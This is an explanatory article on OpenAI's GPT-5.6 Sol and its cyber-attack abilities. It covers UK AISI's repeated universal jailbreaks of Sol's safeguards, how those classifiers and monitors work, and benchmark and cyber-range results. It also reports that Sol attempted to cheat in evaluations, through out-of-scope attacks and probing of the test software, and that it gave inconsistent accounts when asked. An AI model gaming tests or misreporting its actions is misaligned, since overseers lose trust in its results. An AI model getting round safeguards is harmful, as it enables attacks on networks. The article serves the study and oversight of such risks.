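# Offensive cyber capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak findings

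## What are GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI Security Institute and a universal jailbreak?

GPT-5.6 Sol is an AI model made by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. It can write and run computer code, and it is skilled enough at computer security to help people repair software or break into it. Before the public release, OpenAI gave access to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI measured how well Sol could attack computer systems. It also tried to get past the protections meant to keep the public from using Sol for such attacks. In every round of that work so far, it found universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that each work for many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports both sets of results.

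### The GPT-5.6 family

GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes. Sol is the largest and most capable, Terra is cheaper, and Luna is the cheapest and fastest. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the number marks the generation and the names mark tiers that OpenAI can update separately.

OpenAI released the models in two stages. On 26 June 2026 it opened a preview to a small group of trusted partners, limiting access at the US government's request. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune the same day that customers first needed government clearance, a stricter condition than the one OpenAI described. On 9 July OpenAI released all three models to the public in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026).

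Sol is no longer OpenAI's strongest model. Eight weeks after Sol's public release, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which the company's *Safety overview* (2026) ranks above every model it had broadly deployed before. OpenAI's release notes of 26 October 2026 also mention a newer Sol model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

### The AI Security Institute

The UK government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. AISI describes itself on its website as a research organisation inside government, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million of funding a year. It tests leading AI systems before and after launch, advises policymakers and pays for outside research.

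Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model for this testing and depends on developers' goodwill. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. It also does not guarantee that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the public one.

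So the developer has a large say in how closely AISI can examine a model. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic have given AISI fairly deep access. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that both companies have supplied internal tools and unpublished details of their safeguards. This is called grey-box testing, because the tester has some inside information about the protections but not full access to the system.

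### The vocabulary of computer attacks

A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone could use to do something they aren't permitted to do. An exploit is working code that uses that flaw. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit take different skills. Many flaws only make a program crash, and turning a crash into control of the machine can be far harder than finding the crash.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. The maker has had no chance to fix it, so even users who install every update remain exposed.

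Testers use artificial settings to measure skill with such flaws. A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a self-contained security puzzle in which recovering a hidden string of characters proves that the player has solved it. A cyber range is larger. It is a realistic simulation of a computer network, with no real users, in which an attacker has to complete many steps in order.

An agentic task is one that a model carries out over many steps, using tools and choosing each step based on the results of earlier ones. Cyber ranges and real intrusions both require this kind of work, so a single good answer helps an attacker only a little.

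### Refusals and filters

OpenAI protects Sol in two ways. One is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline prohibited requests, including disguised ones. Defenders and attackers look for the same flaws, so the policy behind the training has to allow some ordinary security work and prohibit some. OpenAI lets anyone use the model for security education, debugging and human-led searches for vulnerabilities. It prohibits developing advanced malware, and also some research that could be legitimate but is dangerous in the wrong hands, such as long autonomous hunts for vulnerabilities or chains of exploits aimed at other people's live systems.

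The other protection is a set of system-level safeguards, which are separate programs around the model that can block an answer it would otherwise give. For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it generates an answer. If that activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output for a second check, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. A fast classifier also scans every conversation for cyber or biological topics. It passes what it flags to a slower model, the safety reasoner, which compares the response with a list of threats and blocks high-risk responses.

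Trained refusal is like a shop assistant who has learned not to sell fireworks to children. A system-level safeguard is like a till that locks until a supervisor has checked the sale, so a child who persuades the assistant may still be unable to buy the fireworks.

Two further measures apply to users rather than to single answers. OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly attempt risky work, and it may restrict, suspend or ban them. It also runs Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme where vetted security professionals can get some of the help that the filters block for everyone else. OpenAI still monitors these users and blocks their requests in the most dangerous categories.

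### One-off and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. In one of its evaluations, OpenAI tests jailbreaks against the model with most of the surrounding safeguards absent, so an attacker only has to overcome the model's trained refusals. A jailbreak of the public product also has to get past the filters.

A one-off jailbreak gets a model to answer one particular prohibited request, while a universal jailbreak works on many without being redesigned for each. A universal jailbreak may still fail sometimes. When OpenAI hired private firms to attack the GPT-5.6 safeguards, a universal jailbreak first had to produce prohibited output on several test examples, and was then tried on longer tasks.

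OpenAI focuses on universal jailbreaks because, it argues, useful help with hacking is agentic and takes dozens to hundreds of turns (exchanges with the model). If the attacker needs a new jailbreak for each turn, the model does the task worse and the attacker's costs rise exponentially.

OpenAI's claim that completing a task with improvised jailbreaks gets exponentially harder as the task gets longer depends on failures having serious consequences for the attacker. Suppose each improvised jailbreak works nine times in ten, independently of the others, and the task takes 100 turns. If one failure ends the attempt, the chance of finishing is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. But if the attacker can simply try again after each failure, the same 100 turns take about 111 tries on average, and the protection is only a nuisance. Account reviews and bans can make failures more serious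 by turning a blocked turn into a lost account.

A universal jailbreak removes most of this difficulty in either case, because an attacker who has found one can use it on every turn. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model, and it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

### High and Critical

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, a policy for capabilities that could lead to severe harm, to decide how much protection a model needs based on what it can do. The framework has two capability levels that trigger safeguards, High and the more serious Critical, and each has a specific definition for cybersecurity.

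A model has High capability if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this either by automating entire operations against reasonably hardened targets, meaning systems whose owners have taken sensible steps to secure them, or by automating both the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

Critical also has two criteria, and a model needs to meet only one. The first is finding zero-days and building working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human involvement. The second is devising a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carrying out the whole attack when given only a broad goal.

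The definitions leave room for judgement. The levels differ partly in whether the target is "reasonably hardened" or "hardened", and the company that wrote the framework also wants to sell the model. Still, the levels are recognisably different. A High model can take over much of the labour that limits how many attacks a group can mount, while a Critical model could defeat strong defences with hardly any human skill.

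OpenAI rated Sol, Terra and Luna High, not Critical. It had already released its first High-rated model in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and GPT-5.5, Sol's immediate predecessor, was also rated High. Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical.

### Two questions for a tester

A High rating describes a model's ability. Finding out whether a member of the public can access that ability requires a separate test. The AI Security Institute lists the two questions under separate research areas. Its cyber misuse research examines how much AI systems can assist with attacks, and its safeguards research examines how well current protections prevent misuse.

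To answer the first question, testers set the model tasks such as CTF puzzles and cyber ranges and count how many it completes. Safeguards can lower this count, because a model that refuses a puzzle scores the same as one that cannot solve it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measured Sol's knowledge of biology, tested it with the system-level biological filters switched off. To answer the second question, testers pose as a user who wants forbidden help and see whether they can get it. Testers can't infer one answer from the other, because a model's protections may be strong or weak however capable it is.

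AISI tested Sol's ability to carry out cyberattacks and its resistance to jailbreaks in separate exercises. Sol's scores on the attack tasks measure its ability and do not come from a jailbroken model.

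## What did the institute report about its jailbreaks?

OpenAI described AISI's jailbreak tests in one paragraph of the July system card, which gave no figures. OpenAI wrote that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing so far, and had often needed only hours to develop them. Some of the jailbreaks let the model complete long tasks in vulnerability discovery and exploit development. OpenAI had worked on fixes for the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected to find similar ones with further testing.

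### How the tests worked

AISI tested the system in rounds. Its testers looked for jailbreaks and reported them to OpenAI, OpenAI changed the system in response, and the testers tried again. Security professionals call this kind of authorised attack red-teaming.

OpenAI gave the testers extensive grey-box access. They could read the written reasoning of the safety reasoner, the model that decides whether to block a response. They also had the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and could see in real time how the classifiers labelled their attempts. OpenAI points out that a real attacker would have none of this access.

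Such access suits an exercise meant to find weaknesses so that the developer can fix them. It also makes it harder to infer from the results what members of the public could do, because a tester who can see why the system blocked one attempt can plan the next one better. AISI's success shows that the weaknesses existed, but not how long someone without that access would need to find them.

### Universal jailbreaks in every round

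AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, even though OpenAI kept improving the system in response to AISI's reports. This matters more than success in any single round, because a single jailbreak might depend on one oversight that OpenAI could correct.

OpenAI mentions "several" rounds but does not give the number. The number matters because a long unbroken run of successes would be better evidence than a short one that the weakness is hard to remove. Suppose AISI had the same independent chance of success in each round. If that chance were 37%, AISI would succeed in three out of three rounds about one time in twenty. For ten successes in ten rounds to be equally likely, the chance would have to be 74%. This calculation is simplified, since the real rounds were not independent. OpenAI was repairing the system while the testers were learning about it.

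OpenAI also did not publish how the rounds compared, so its account doesn't show whether the safeguards improved. AISI may have needed an afternoon to find a jailbreak in the first round and two weeks in the last, which would mean the safeguards were getting much better, or it may have needed an afternoon every time.

OpenAI did not report how many requests AISI tried with each jailbreak or how many succeeded, so it is also unclear how universal the jailbreaks were.

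The claim covers only the cyber domain, so it doesn't support any conclusion about the safeguards for biology. OpenAI refers to "this model" in the paragraph without naming Sol, Terra or Luna, but most likely means Sol, since it is the flagship. The result may not apply to Luna, which runs without the new classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity.

### Long tasks, developed within hours

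The institute found jailbreaks that allowed long agentic tasks, which OpenAI called its highest priority for blocking when it described its work with private testers. OpenAI built its cyber monitors partly to stop users outside the trusted access scheme from using the model for large-scale agentic vulnerability research and chained exploits. An attacker whose jailbreak keeps working through a long run does not need a new one for each turn.

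OpenAI described AISI's findings as "including" such jailbreaks, so others may have worked only on shorter requests. OpenAI did not publish the proportion or describe the tasks, and a completed task can be much less than a completed attack. Vulnerability discovery can mean finding a flaw in a small test program or in a widely used browser, and the second would worry a defender far more.

A jailbreak also cannot give a model skills it lacks. In OpenAI's cyber tests, Sol found vulnerabilities and built pieces of exploits but could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by itself. AISI's jailbreak finding is compatible with that result.

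AISI often developed its jailbreaks within hours. OpenAI wanted its safeguards to make jailbreaking take considerable time and effort, but they did not reliably do so for expert testers with grey-box access.

OpenAI did not publish the exact times, so "within hours" could mean two hours or twenty, and "often" implies that some jailbreaks took longer. OpenAI also did not report how many people worked on each jailbreak or how much computing power they used.

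Earlier experience may also have shortened the work, in which case the few hours of development built on much longer preparation. OpenAI wrote that its private testers build up knowledge and techniques over many launches rather than starting from scratch with each model. AISI had attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards only months before.

### Performance on public benchmarks

AISI's jailbreaks "appeared to preserve" the model's capabilities on public offensive cybersecurity benchmarks, which are standard sets of attack tasks. A jailbreak can make a model comply but also make it less capable, and OpenAI checks for this loss when it tests its own jailbreaks. If AISI's jailbreaks did preserve the model's capabilities, an attacker using one would get close to the model's full capability, at least on tasks like those in the benchmarks.

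OpenAI did not name the benchmarks or publish any scores from them, so outsiders cannot tell how precise the measurement behind "appeared to preserve" was, or how large a loss the testers might have missed. For example, if a jailbreak cut a model's true success rate on a 50-task benchmark from 80% to 70%, comparing one run with the jailbreak to one without could easily miss the drop. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 9 percentage points, nearly as large as the 10-point drop itself.

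OpenAI published scores with and without a jailbreak that it found through its own automated search, but it published no such comparison for AISI's jailbreaks. AISI's attack tests of Sol do not provide one either, because they measured the model's ability in a separate exercise.

### Fixes, and the jailbreaks still to come

By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that AISI reported. This means OpenAI tried to get the jailbreaks working itself, and to change the system so that they would stop working or work less well. The quoted wording leaves open whether it succeeded.

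Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI was firmer about the findings of four private red-teaming organisations, writing that it had mitigated all of them before launch. Those organisations tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. The card's introduction says OpenAI's usual practice is to reproduce, mitigate and retest each reported jailbreak. The paragraph on AISI mentions no retest, so it does not establish that the final fixes stopped AISI's jailbreaks or that AISI had a chance to check.

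The evidence is too limited to conclude that AISI found harder problems than the private testers, who could see about as much of how the safeguards worked. A tester can remain confident of finding another jailbreak even after the developer has fixed every one the tester reported. OpenAI published AISI's expectation about future jailbreaks but not the private testers' expectations.

AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks. Its success in every round so far supports that forecast. OpenAI was working on the specific jailbreaks in AISI's reports, but AISI thought that more of the same kind remained, so the fixes offer limited reassurance. OpenAI did not report how long AISI expected it to take to find another.

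### Whose account it is

All of this is OpenAI's summary of AISI's work. OpenAI did not quote AISI, publish AISI's reports, or say whether AISI had approved the wording.

The central finding is that outside testers kept finding jailbreaks and expected to find more. It is credible because a company has little reason to invent bad news about its own product. Vaguer phrases, such as "worked to reproduce and mitigate", deserve more caution because the company may have left out less flattering details for commercial reasons.

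AISI has published a study involving Sol under its own name, but it concerns cheating in AISI's cyber evaluations rather than jailbreaks. The study, published on 21 July, counts a model as cheating when it takes an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach its goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that Sol attempted this in 12.6% of test runs. Unlike a jailbreak, which a user carries out, this cheating is the model's own behaviour during a test.

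As of late November, AISI's blog listed no separate report on Sol's safeguards, and its newest post was from 26 October. A 23 July post covers stress-testing AI companies' internal monitors, but AISI does not present it as a report on Sol. Without a report from AISI, outsiders cannot check OpenAI's summary against the testers' own account.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on 26 June for the limited preview, has no section on AISI's jailbreaks. In it, OpenAI mentioned external testers in general terms and promised an updated card for the full release. The AISI paragraph appeared in that update on 9 July, the day the models were released to the public, so outsiders had no time to discuss the finding beforehand.

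OpenAI gave no dates for AISI's testing. Several rounds of attack and repair had to happen before 9 July, so the testing very probably began in June or earlier. The preview card does not include the finding, perhaps because the work was unfinished or because OpenAI chose to save it for the fuller version.

In the July card, OpenAI also added to its list of main points that it was taking a more conservative approach while it strengthened the system against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defences. It also narrowed a reassurance in the chapter on safeguards. In June, OpenAI had written that models were better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. In July, it made a narrower claim, that models were better at this defensive work than at completing whole attacks on hardened targets dependably and without human help. A model that fits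 the July description could still be good at exploiting weaker targets or helping a human attacker. OpenAI did not connect either change to AISI's results, and the older wording remains in the July introduction.

By 25 August, OpenAI had added a passage about prompt injection (an attack that places hostile instructions in material the model reads) to the online card, but it had not changed a word of the paragraph on AISI. "Thus far" in that paragraph therefore still meant "up to the launch", and later readers could not tell from it whether AISI had tested again.

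On 6 August, OpenAI introduced a new version of Sol for ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex and ChatGPT Work (*GPT-5.6*, 2026). OpenAI reported no new AISI safeguards test for the August model and wrote that the model used the safeguards developed for its predecessor.

On OpenAI's tests of trained refusal, the August model scored higher than the earlier version on examples from real use (0.999, up from 0.981) and lower on artificial ones (0.982, down from 0.998). Those tests measure the model's responses without the monitors around it, so they don't show whether AISI's jailbreaks would work on the complete August system.

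On 1 September, while preparing to release its stronger model Astra, OpenAI described regression testing (retrying old attacks after a system changes) to make sure that all jailbreaks from earlier testing periods remained covered. "All" would naturally include AISI's jailbreaks, so this is some evidence that OpenAI kept checking them. But OpenAI ran these checks itself, for a different model, and did not mention AISI retesting Sol. In the July card, it had committed to further work with AISI, including more testing of the model, but gave no date.

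### The earlier test of GPT-5.5

OpenAI reported in its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 that AISI had also found a universal jailbreak for that model's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert red-teaming. The jailbreak drew prohibited content from the model on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agentic settings.

This account is more specific than the one for Sol because it gives a time and identifies the set of queries on which the jailbreak worked. OpenAI chose the queries, so AISI could not have picked only those that suited its method, but OpenAI did not publish how many there were. Success meant that the model produced prohibited content, which might not have worked in a real attack.

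OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards. AISI could not verify whether the final version worked, because the copy OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. For GPT-5.5, by contrast, OpenAI reported that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from the private red-teaming campaigns.

AISI also published its own post, "Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities", which Willison (2026) linked to on 30 April. The title refers to the other half of AISI's work, measuring how well the model could attack. For those measurements, OpenAI gave AISI a version representative of the launch model and one with reduced refusals for cyber tasks, so AISI could measure the model's skill without a jailbreak.

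The two tests do not show whether OpenAI's safeguards became harder to break between April and July. Six hours for GPT-5.5 and "within hours" for Sol could mean the same amount of effort or quite different amounts. OpenAI described AISI's inside access in detail only for the later test, so the testers may have had more help the second time. OpenAI added a new layer of classifiers for Sol, but AISI still often needed only hours to break the safeguards.

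On the fixes, OpenAI disclosed that AISI had been unable to verify GPT-5.5's final configuration and explained why, but it did not disclose whether AISI had tried to verify Sol's.

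## What could the model do in the institute's own attack tests?

Before the public release, AISI tested Sol's attack skills on CTF puzzles and cyber ranges. Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on both. It solved nearly all of the hardest puzzles. It also completed one simulated attack in most of its attempts, but failed every attempt at another.

The scores come from OpenAI's July system card. AISI's blog covers its cyber tests of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but not its pre-release test of Sol. Most details of the test design therefore come from AISI's accounts of testing other models.

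### The conditions of the tests

AISI limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt, counted in tokens (words or parts of words). OpenAI reported that when AISI tested GPT-5.5 in April, the limit was 50 million tokens for a puzzle and 100 million for a cyber range, and scores were still rising as models approached those limits. OpenAI did not publish the limits for Sol's pre-release test. If they were similar, Sol might have scored better with higher limits.

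No published source states whether Sol's safeguards were off during that test, but some of them probably were. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that AISI's cyber tests are standardly run with developers' cyber classifiers switched off, to measure a model's maximum capability. Sol's classifiers were off in the late July test runs involved in the incident. That month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3. They compared it with American models that had system-level safeguards disabled, according to CAISI (2026).

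AISI did not use a jailbreak in these tests, and switching off classifiers does not remove refusal training. OpenAI also supplied a version of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals, but did not mention one for Sol. If Sol declined some steps of an attack, its scores understate its skill.

### Expert-level puzzles

AISI sorts its CTF tasks into four levels by the experience a person would typically need. The lowest is for someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the highest, expert, is for someone with ten or more years in the field. The tasks cover finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking websites, cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). According to AISI, no model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025.

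On these expert tasks, Sol scored 95.0% ± 9.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% ± 11.6%. The intervals overlap, since Sol's runs from 85.2% to the maximum of 100% and GPT-5.5's runs from 73.4% to 96.6%.

Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equally good. If the margins are 95% intervals and the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 7.7 percentage points. The 10-point gap is 1.3 times that. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in five. A puzzle-by-puzzle comparison might give a clearer answer, but OpenAI did not publish one.

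OpenAI did not give the number of puzzles either, but Sol's margin matches what the usual formula gives for 19 solved out of 20. If there were 20, the gap between the models is two puzzles, and Sol left only one unsolved. Sol solved so many of the puzzles that the set can no longer measure much further improvement.

GPT-5.5's scores also show how much these percentages depend on the test. In April, OpenAI reported that it scored 66.7% on AISI's expert tasks when a single attempt counted, and 90.5% when one success in five attempts was enough. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a news report on AISI's own April results, put the figure at 71.4%, and by July the figure was 85.0%.

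AISI's task set probably changed between the April and July results. OpenAI's April margins for the five-attempt scores fit a set of 21 puzzles rather than 20. The version of GPT-5.5 may also have changed, since OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models generally come from recent snapshots. Comparing Sol's 95.0% with the 71.4% from April gives a gap of almost 24 points, but the gap within the July results was 10 points.

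### The Last Ones

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a corporate network of about 20 computers in four subnets (separate sections of the network). The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

The model starts with a connection to the network but no usernames or passwords, and its goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach the database, it has to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal login details and use them to move from one computer to the next. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that the 32 steps fall into nine milestones, and that the original evaluation gave models a standard agent program and a common collection of security tools.

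Sol completed the whole attack in 7 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. With so few attempts, part of the gap could be due to luck. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, measures how unlikely a gap this large would be if the two models were equally good.

Sol completed seven of its ten attempts and GPT-5.5 completed two of its ten. If the models were equally good, the nine completed runs would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 20 attempts, which gives 167,960 possible arrangements. Sol has seven completed runs in 5,400 of these, eight in 450 and nine in 10. It therefore does at least as well as it did in 5,860 arrangements, or 3.5% of the total. Results equally lopsided in GPT-5.5's favour make up another 3.5%, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.07.

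If the models were equally good, a gap this large would appear about one time in fourteen. That probability, about 0.07, narrowly misses the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. It is reasonable to think Sol is better at this attack, especially as it also did better elsewhere, but ten attempts per model are too few to show how much better. Sol's seven successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

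The result for GPT-5.5 is unsettled. OpenAI's April card reported that it completed one run in ten, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported three in ten in May.

| Model | Completed runs of The Last Ones | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | AI Security Institute |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 of 10 | OpenAI, April |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | The Decoder; OpenAI, July |
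| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | AISI, May |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | AISI, May |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 | OpenAI, July |

None of these sources explains why GPT-5.5's count varies. The comparison depends on which count is used, because Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.02 if GPT-5.5 completed one run and 0.18 if it completed three.

GPT-5.5 could already finish the attack on any of the three counts, but Sol did so more reliably. A model that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, so an attacker who could retry freely would probably have succeeded with GPT-5.5 too. Reliability matters more when a failed attempt has consequences, such as alerting the network's owner.

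### Doing Life

Sol did not complete the other range, Doing Life. It reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 got that far in 1 of 10.

Little has been published about this range. According to OpenAI, its network has more protection than The Last Ones, including anti-virus software on every computer, and its designers disabled legacy protocols (old ways for machines to communicate, which are often less secure). Overall, though, the two ranges are similarly difficult.

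The published results don't establish that the extra protection stopped Sol. OpenAI did not describe the last two steps or explain where the other seven attempts ended, and a model can stall because it lacks a particular attack skill or loses track of a long plan. Sol's lead over GPT-5.5, three runs against one, is also too small to mean much (p = 0.58).

Sol might still be able to complete the range despite failing all ten attempts. A model with a one-in-four chance of success on each attempt would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. But Sol completed The Last Ones, which is of similar overall difficulty, in most of its attempts, so success on one simulated network seems to be a poor predictor of success on another.

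In May, AISI's second range was a different one, Cooling Tower, which the later version of Mythos Preview had completed in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI published no result for Sol on Cooling Tower.

### What AISI concluded about real networks

AISI judged that Sol can attack at least small company networks with weak security if it already has access to the network and someone has directed it to attack. In April, AISI was more tentative about GPT-5.5, writing that the result "may indicate" such an ability. The firmer judgement on Sol is consistent with it completing more runs than GPT-5.5.

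AISI uses "weak security" to mean a network with no active defences, minimal monitoring and slow responses to an intrusion. The Last Ones closely matches that description. It has no defenders or defensive tools, and it does not penalise a model for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. The range therefore cannot show whether Sol can avoid detection. A model that succeeds after hundreds of noisy attempts gets the same score as one that goes straight to the target unnoticed.

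The condition about access leaves out the first stage of a normal attack, in which an outsider gets into the network, perhaps by tricking an employee or breaking into an internet-facing server. AISI's ranges start after that point. The condition about direction means that a person chose the target and the goal, so the judgement concerns what Sol can do for an attacker, not whether it would start an attack by itself.

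AISI also cautioned that its test environments are materially simpler and smaller than real company networks. In their joint assessment, AISI and CAISI add that The Last Ones contains an intentional attack path. A real network may not have one, and an intruder could spend days looking for it.

The individual weaknesses are realistic, however. AISI built its ranges around problems common in working systems, such as software without the latest security updates, faulty settings and reused passwords. Sol's result should carry over best to a small firm that has those problems and nobody watching its network. The result is much weaker evidence for a company with a security team, and AISI's judgement does not cover that case. AISI wrote in May that it was working on adding active defences to its tests.

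### Sol and Claude Mythos 5

In July, AISI published a wider comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It mainly covers how far models that anyone can download lag behind the frontier, but its chart for The Last Ones also includes Sol and Claude Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model than Mythos Preview. Sol had the best result, ahead of Mythos 5, and both came close to completing the attack on average, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

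The chart shows the average number of steps completed, usually over ten runs, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. This average counts partial progress. For instance, a model that finished all 32 steps in seven runs and stopped around step 20 in the other three would average about 28.5. AISI and CAISI reported that same average later in July for the most capable American models, which they did not name. The first version of Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps, so the best models had come much closer to finishing every time.

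Sol's lead over Mythos 5 is less certain. AISI did not discuss it in the text or give a figure. In the joint assessment, the two best results among publicly released closed models (those whose developers keep the parameters private) were 7 and 6 completed runs out of ten. Sol's score in OpenAI's card matches the 7. Even if the 6 is Mythos 5's score, a one-run difference is too small to rank the models, since two models that each succeed 65% of the time would get different totals in ten attempts each about four times in five.

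AISI treats comparisons from its ranges as weaker evidence than those from its puzzles because it has far fewer ranges. The safest reading is that Sol and Mythos 5 were both near the top on this one network in July, and well ahead of the models AISI tested at the start of the year.

### Attempted cheating

Cheating could also inflate a model's scores. In AISI's study of the problem, Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs, the second-highest rate. The rates for the other models were 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI had not prompted any of the models to cheat.

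Common ways of cheating included searching the internet for a solution, attacking a computer that was not the target, and probing the evaluation software in case it leaked the answer. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and suspects that the details of training matter more. It does not assume that a model that cheats intends to deceive.

AISI used another AI model to search the records of the runs for cheating, and checked this monitor against examples that people had identified. Because the monitor may miss some cases, AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds. Asking the models was unreliable because they did not consistently admit what they had done. AISI quotes Sol calling its behaviour acceptable once and unacceptable another time.

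According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, staff read the transcripts behind its published capability scores to make sure that cheating has not inflated them. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in any result it has reported. The 12.6% is therefore a rate of attempts, and subtracting it from Sol's scores would be a mistake. AISI did not explain whether it marks a run with detected cheating as a failure, discards it or repeats it.

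That assurance covers AISI's own published evaluations, but Sol's pre-release scores appeared in OpenAI's card. AISI very likely reviewed those runs in the same way, though neither organisation has confirmed it. With only ten runs, a single mistake would matter. If Sol attempted to cheat at the same rate on The Last Ones, the chance of at least one attempt in its ten runs would be about 74%. If one of its seven completed runs were invalid, its score would fall to 6 of 10, and the p-value for the comparison with GPT-5.5 would rise from 0.07 to 0.17.

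## What did other tests and real incidents add, and where did the model fail?

AISI's ranges were simulations without active defenders, so they did not show how Sol would perform against real software. OpenAI and Irregular, a private lab that evaluates AI models' offensive security skills, each tested Sol on products in everyday use. Sol found serious new flaws in some of them but failed at most of the hardest tasks. In July 2026, test runs involving Sol also reached real systems outside the tests.

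### OpenAI's puzzles and web applications

OpenAI uses two of its tests to judge whether a model has High capability. It built its internal CTF set from 63 public puzzles that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved even with a lot of computing power. Sol worked on a Linux computer with common attack tools installed and scored 96.7%. GPT-5.5 scored 88.1%, Terra 91.8% and Luna 85.2%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement.

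All three GPT-5.6 models passed the threshold for High on this test. Sol scored so close to the maximum that the puzzles can no longer measure how far its ability exceeds the threshold. The puzzles are public, so a model may have seen written solutions to some of them in training, which would raise its score without making it more skilled.

CVE-Bench is a benchmark of real vulnerabilities in web applications, such as online shops and content-management systems. OpenAI ran 34 of its 40 tasks and left out the rest because of technical problems. Sol received only a general description of its goal and had to find each flaw from outside, without the application's source code.

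OpenAI's security experts consider these flaws fairly straightforward, so the test mainly measures consistency. OpenAI averaged the results of three attempts instead of counting a task as solved if any attempt worked. A consistent model is cheaper to use and harder to detect. The GPT-5.6 models did only slightly better here than their predecessors.

### From a known flaw to a working exploit

OpenAI ran three more benchmarks, which had no threshold, to compare models. Two focus on JavaScript engines, the parts of a web browser that run code from websites, and the third includes one such engine.

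| Benchmark | What earns credit | Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Finding a flaw in a JavaScript engine and triggering it | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| ExploitBench | Each step from a known flaw towards running the attacker's code | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | A complete working exploit for a known flaw | 24.9% | 15.1% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | A complete working exploit for a known flaw | 33.7% | not given |

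Sol scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, which has 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome, and 16 possible milestones for each. OpenAI pooled the milestones that a model reached across five attempts, so a model could earn full credit for a vulnerability without reaching every milestone in any one attempt. The score therefore does not mean that Sol broke into the engine 73.5% of the time. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78%.

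ExploitGym is stricter because a partial exploit earns nothing and an AI judge checks that the model used the intended flaw and not a shortcut. It has 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the core of the Linux operating system. Under the two-hour limit, Sol scored 24.9%, about two-thirds higher than GPT-5.5's best result of 15.1%, though OpenAI wrote that Sol "almost doubles" that result.

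Some of the ExploitGym tasks may be impossible. In its later technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, out of a total it gave as 898. If all 198 are impossible, Sol's 33.7% would mean it solved about 43% of the rest. This estimate is rough because the two totals differ.

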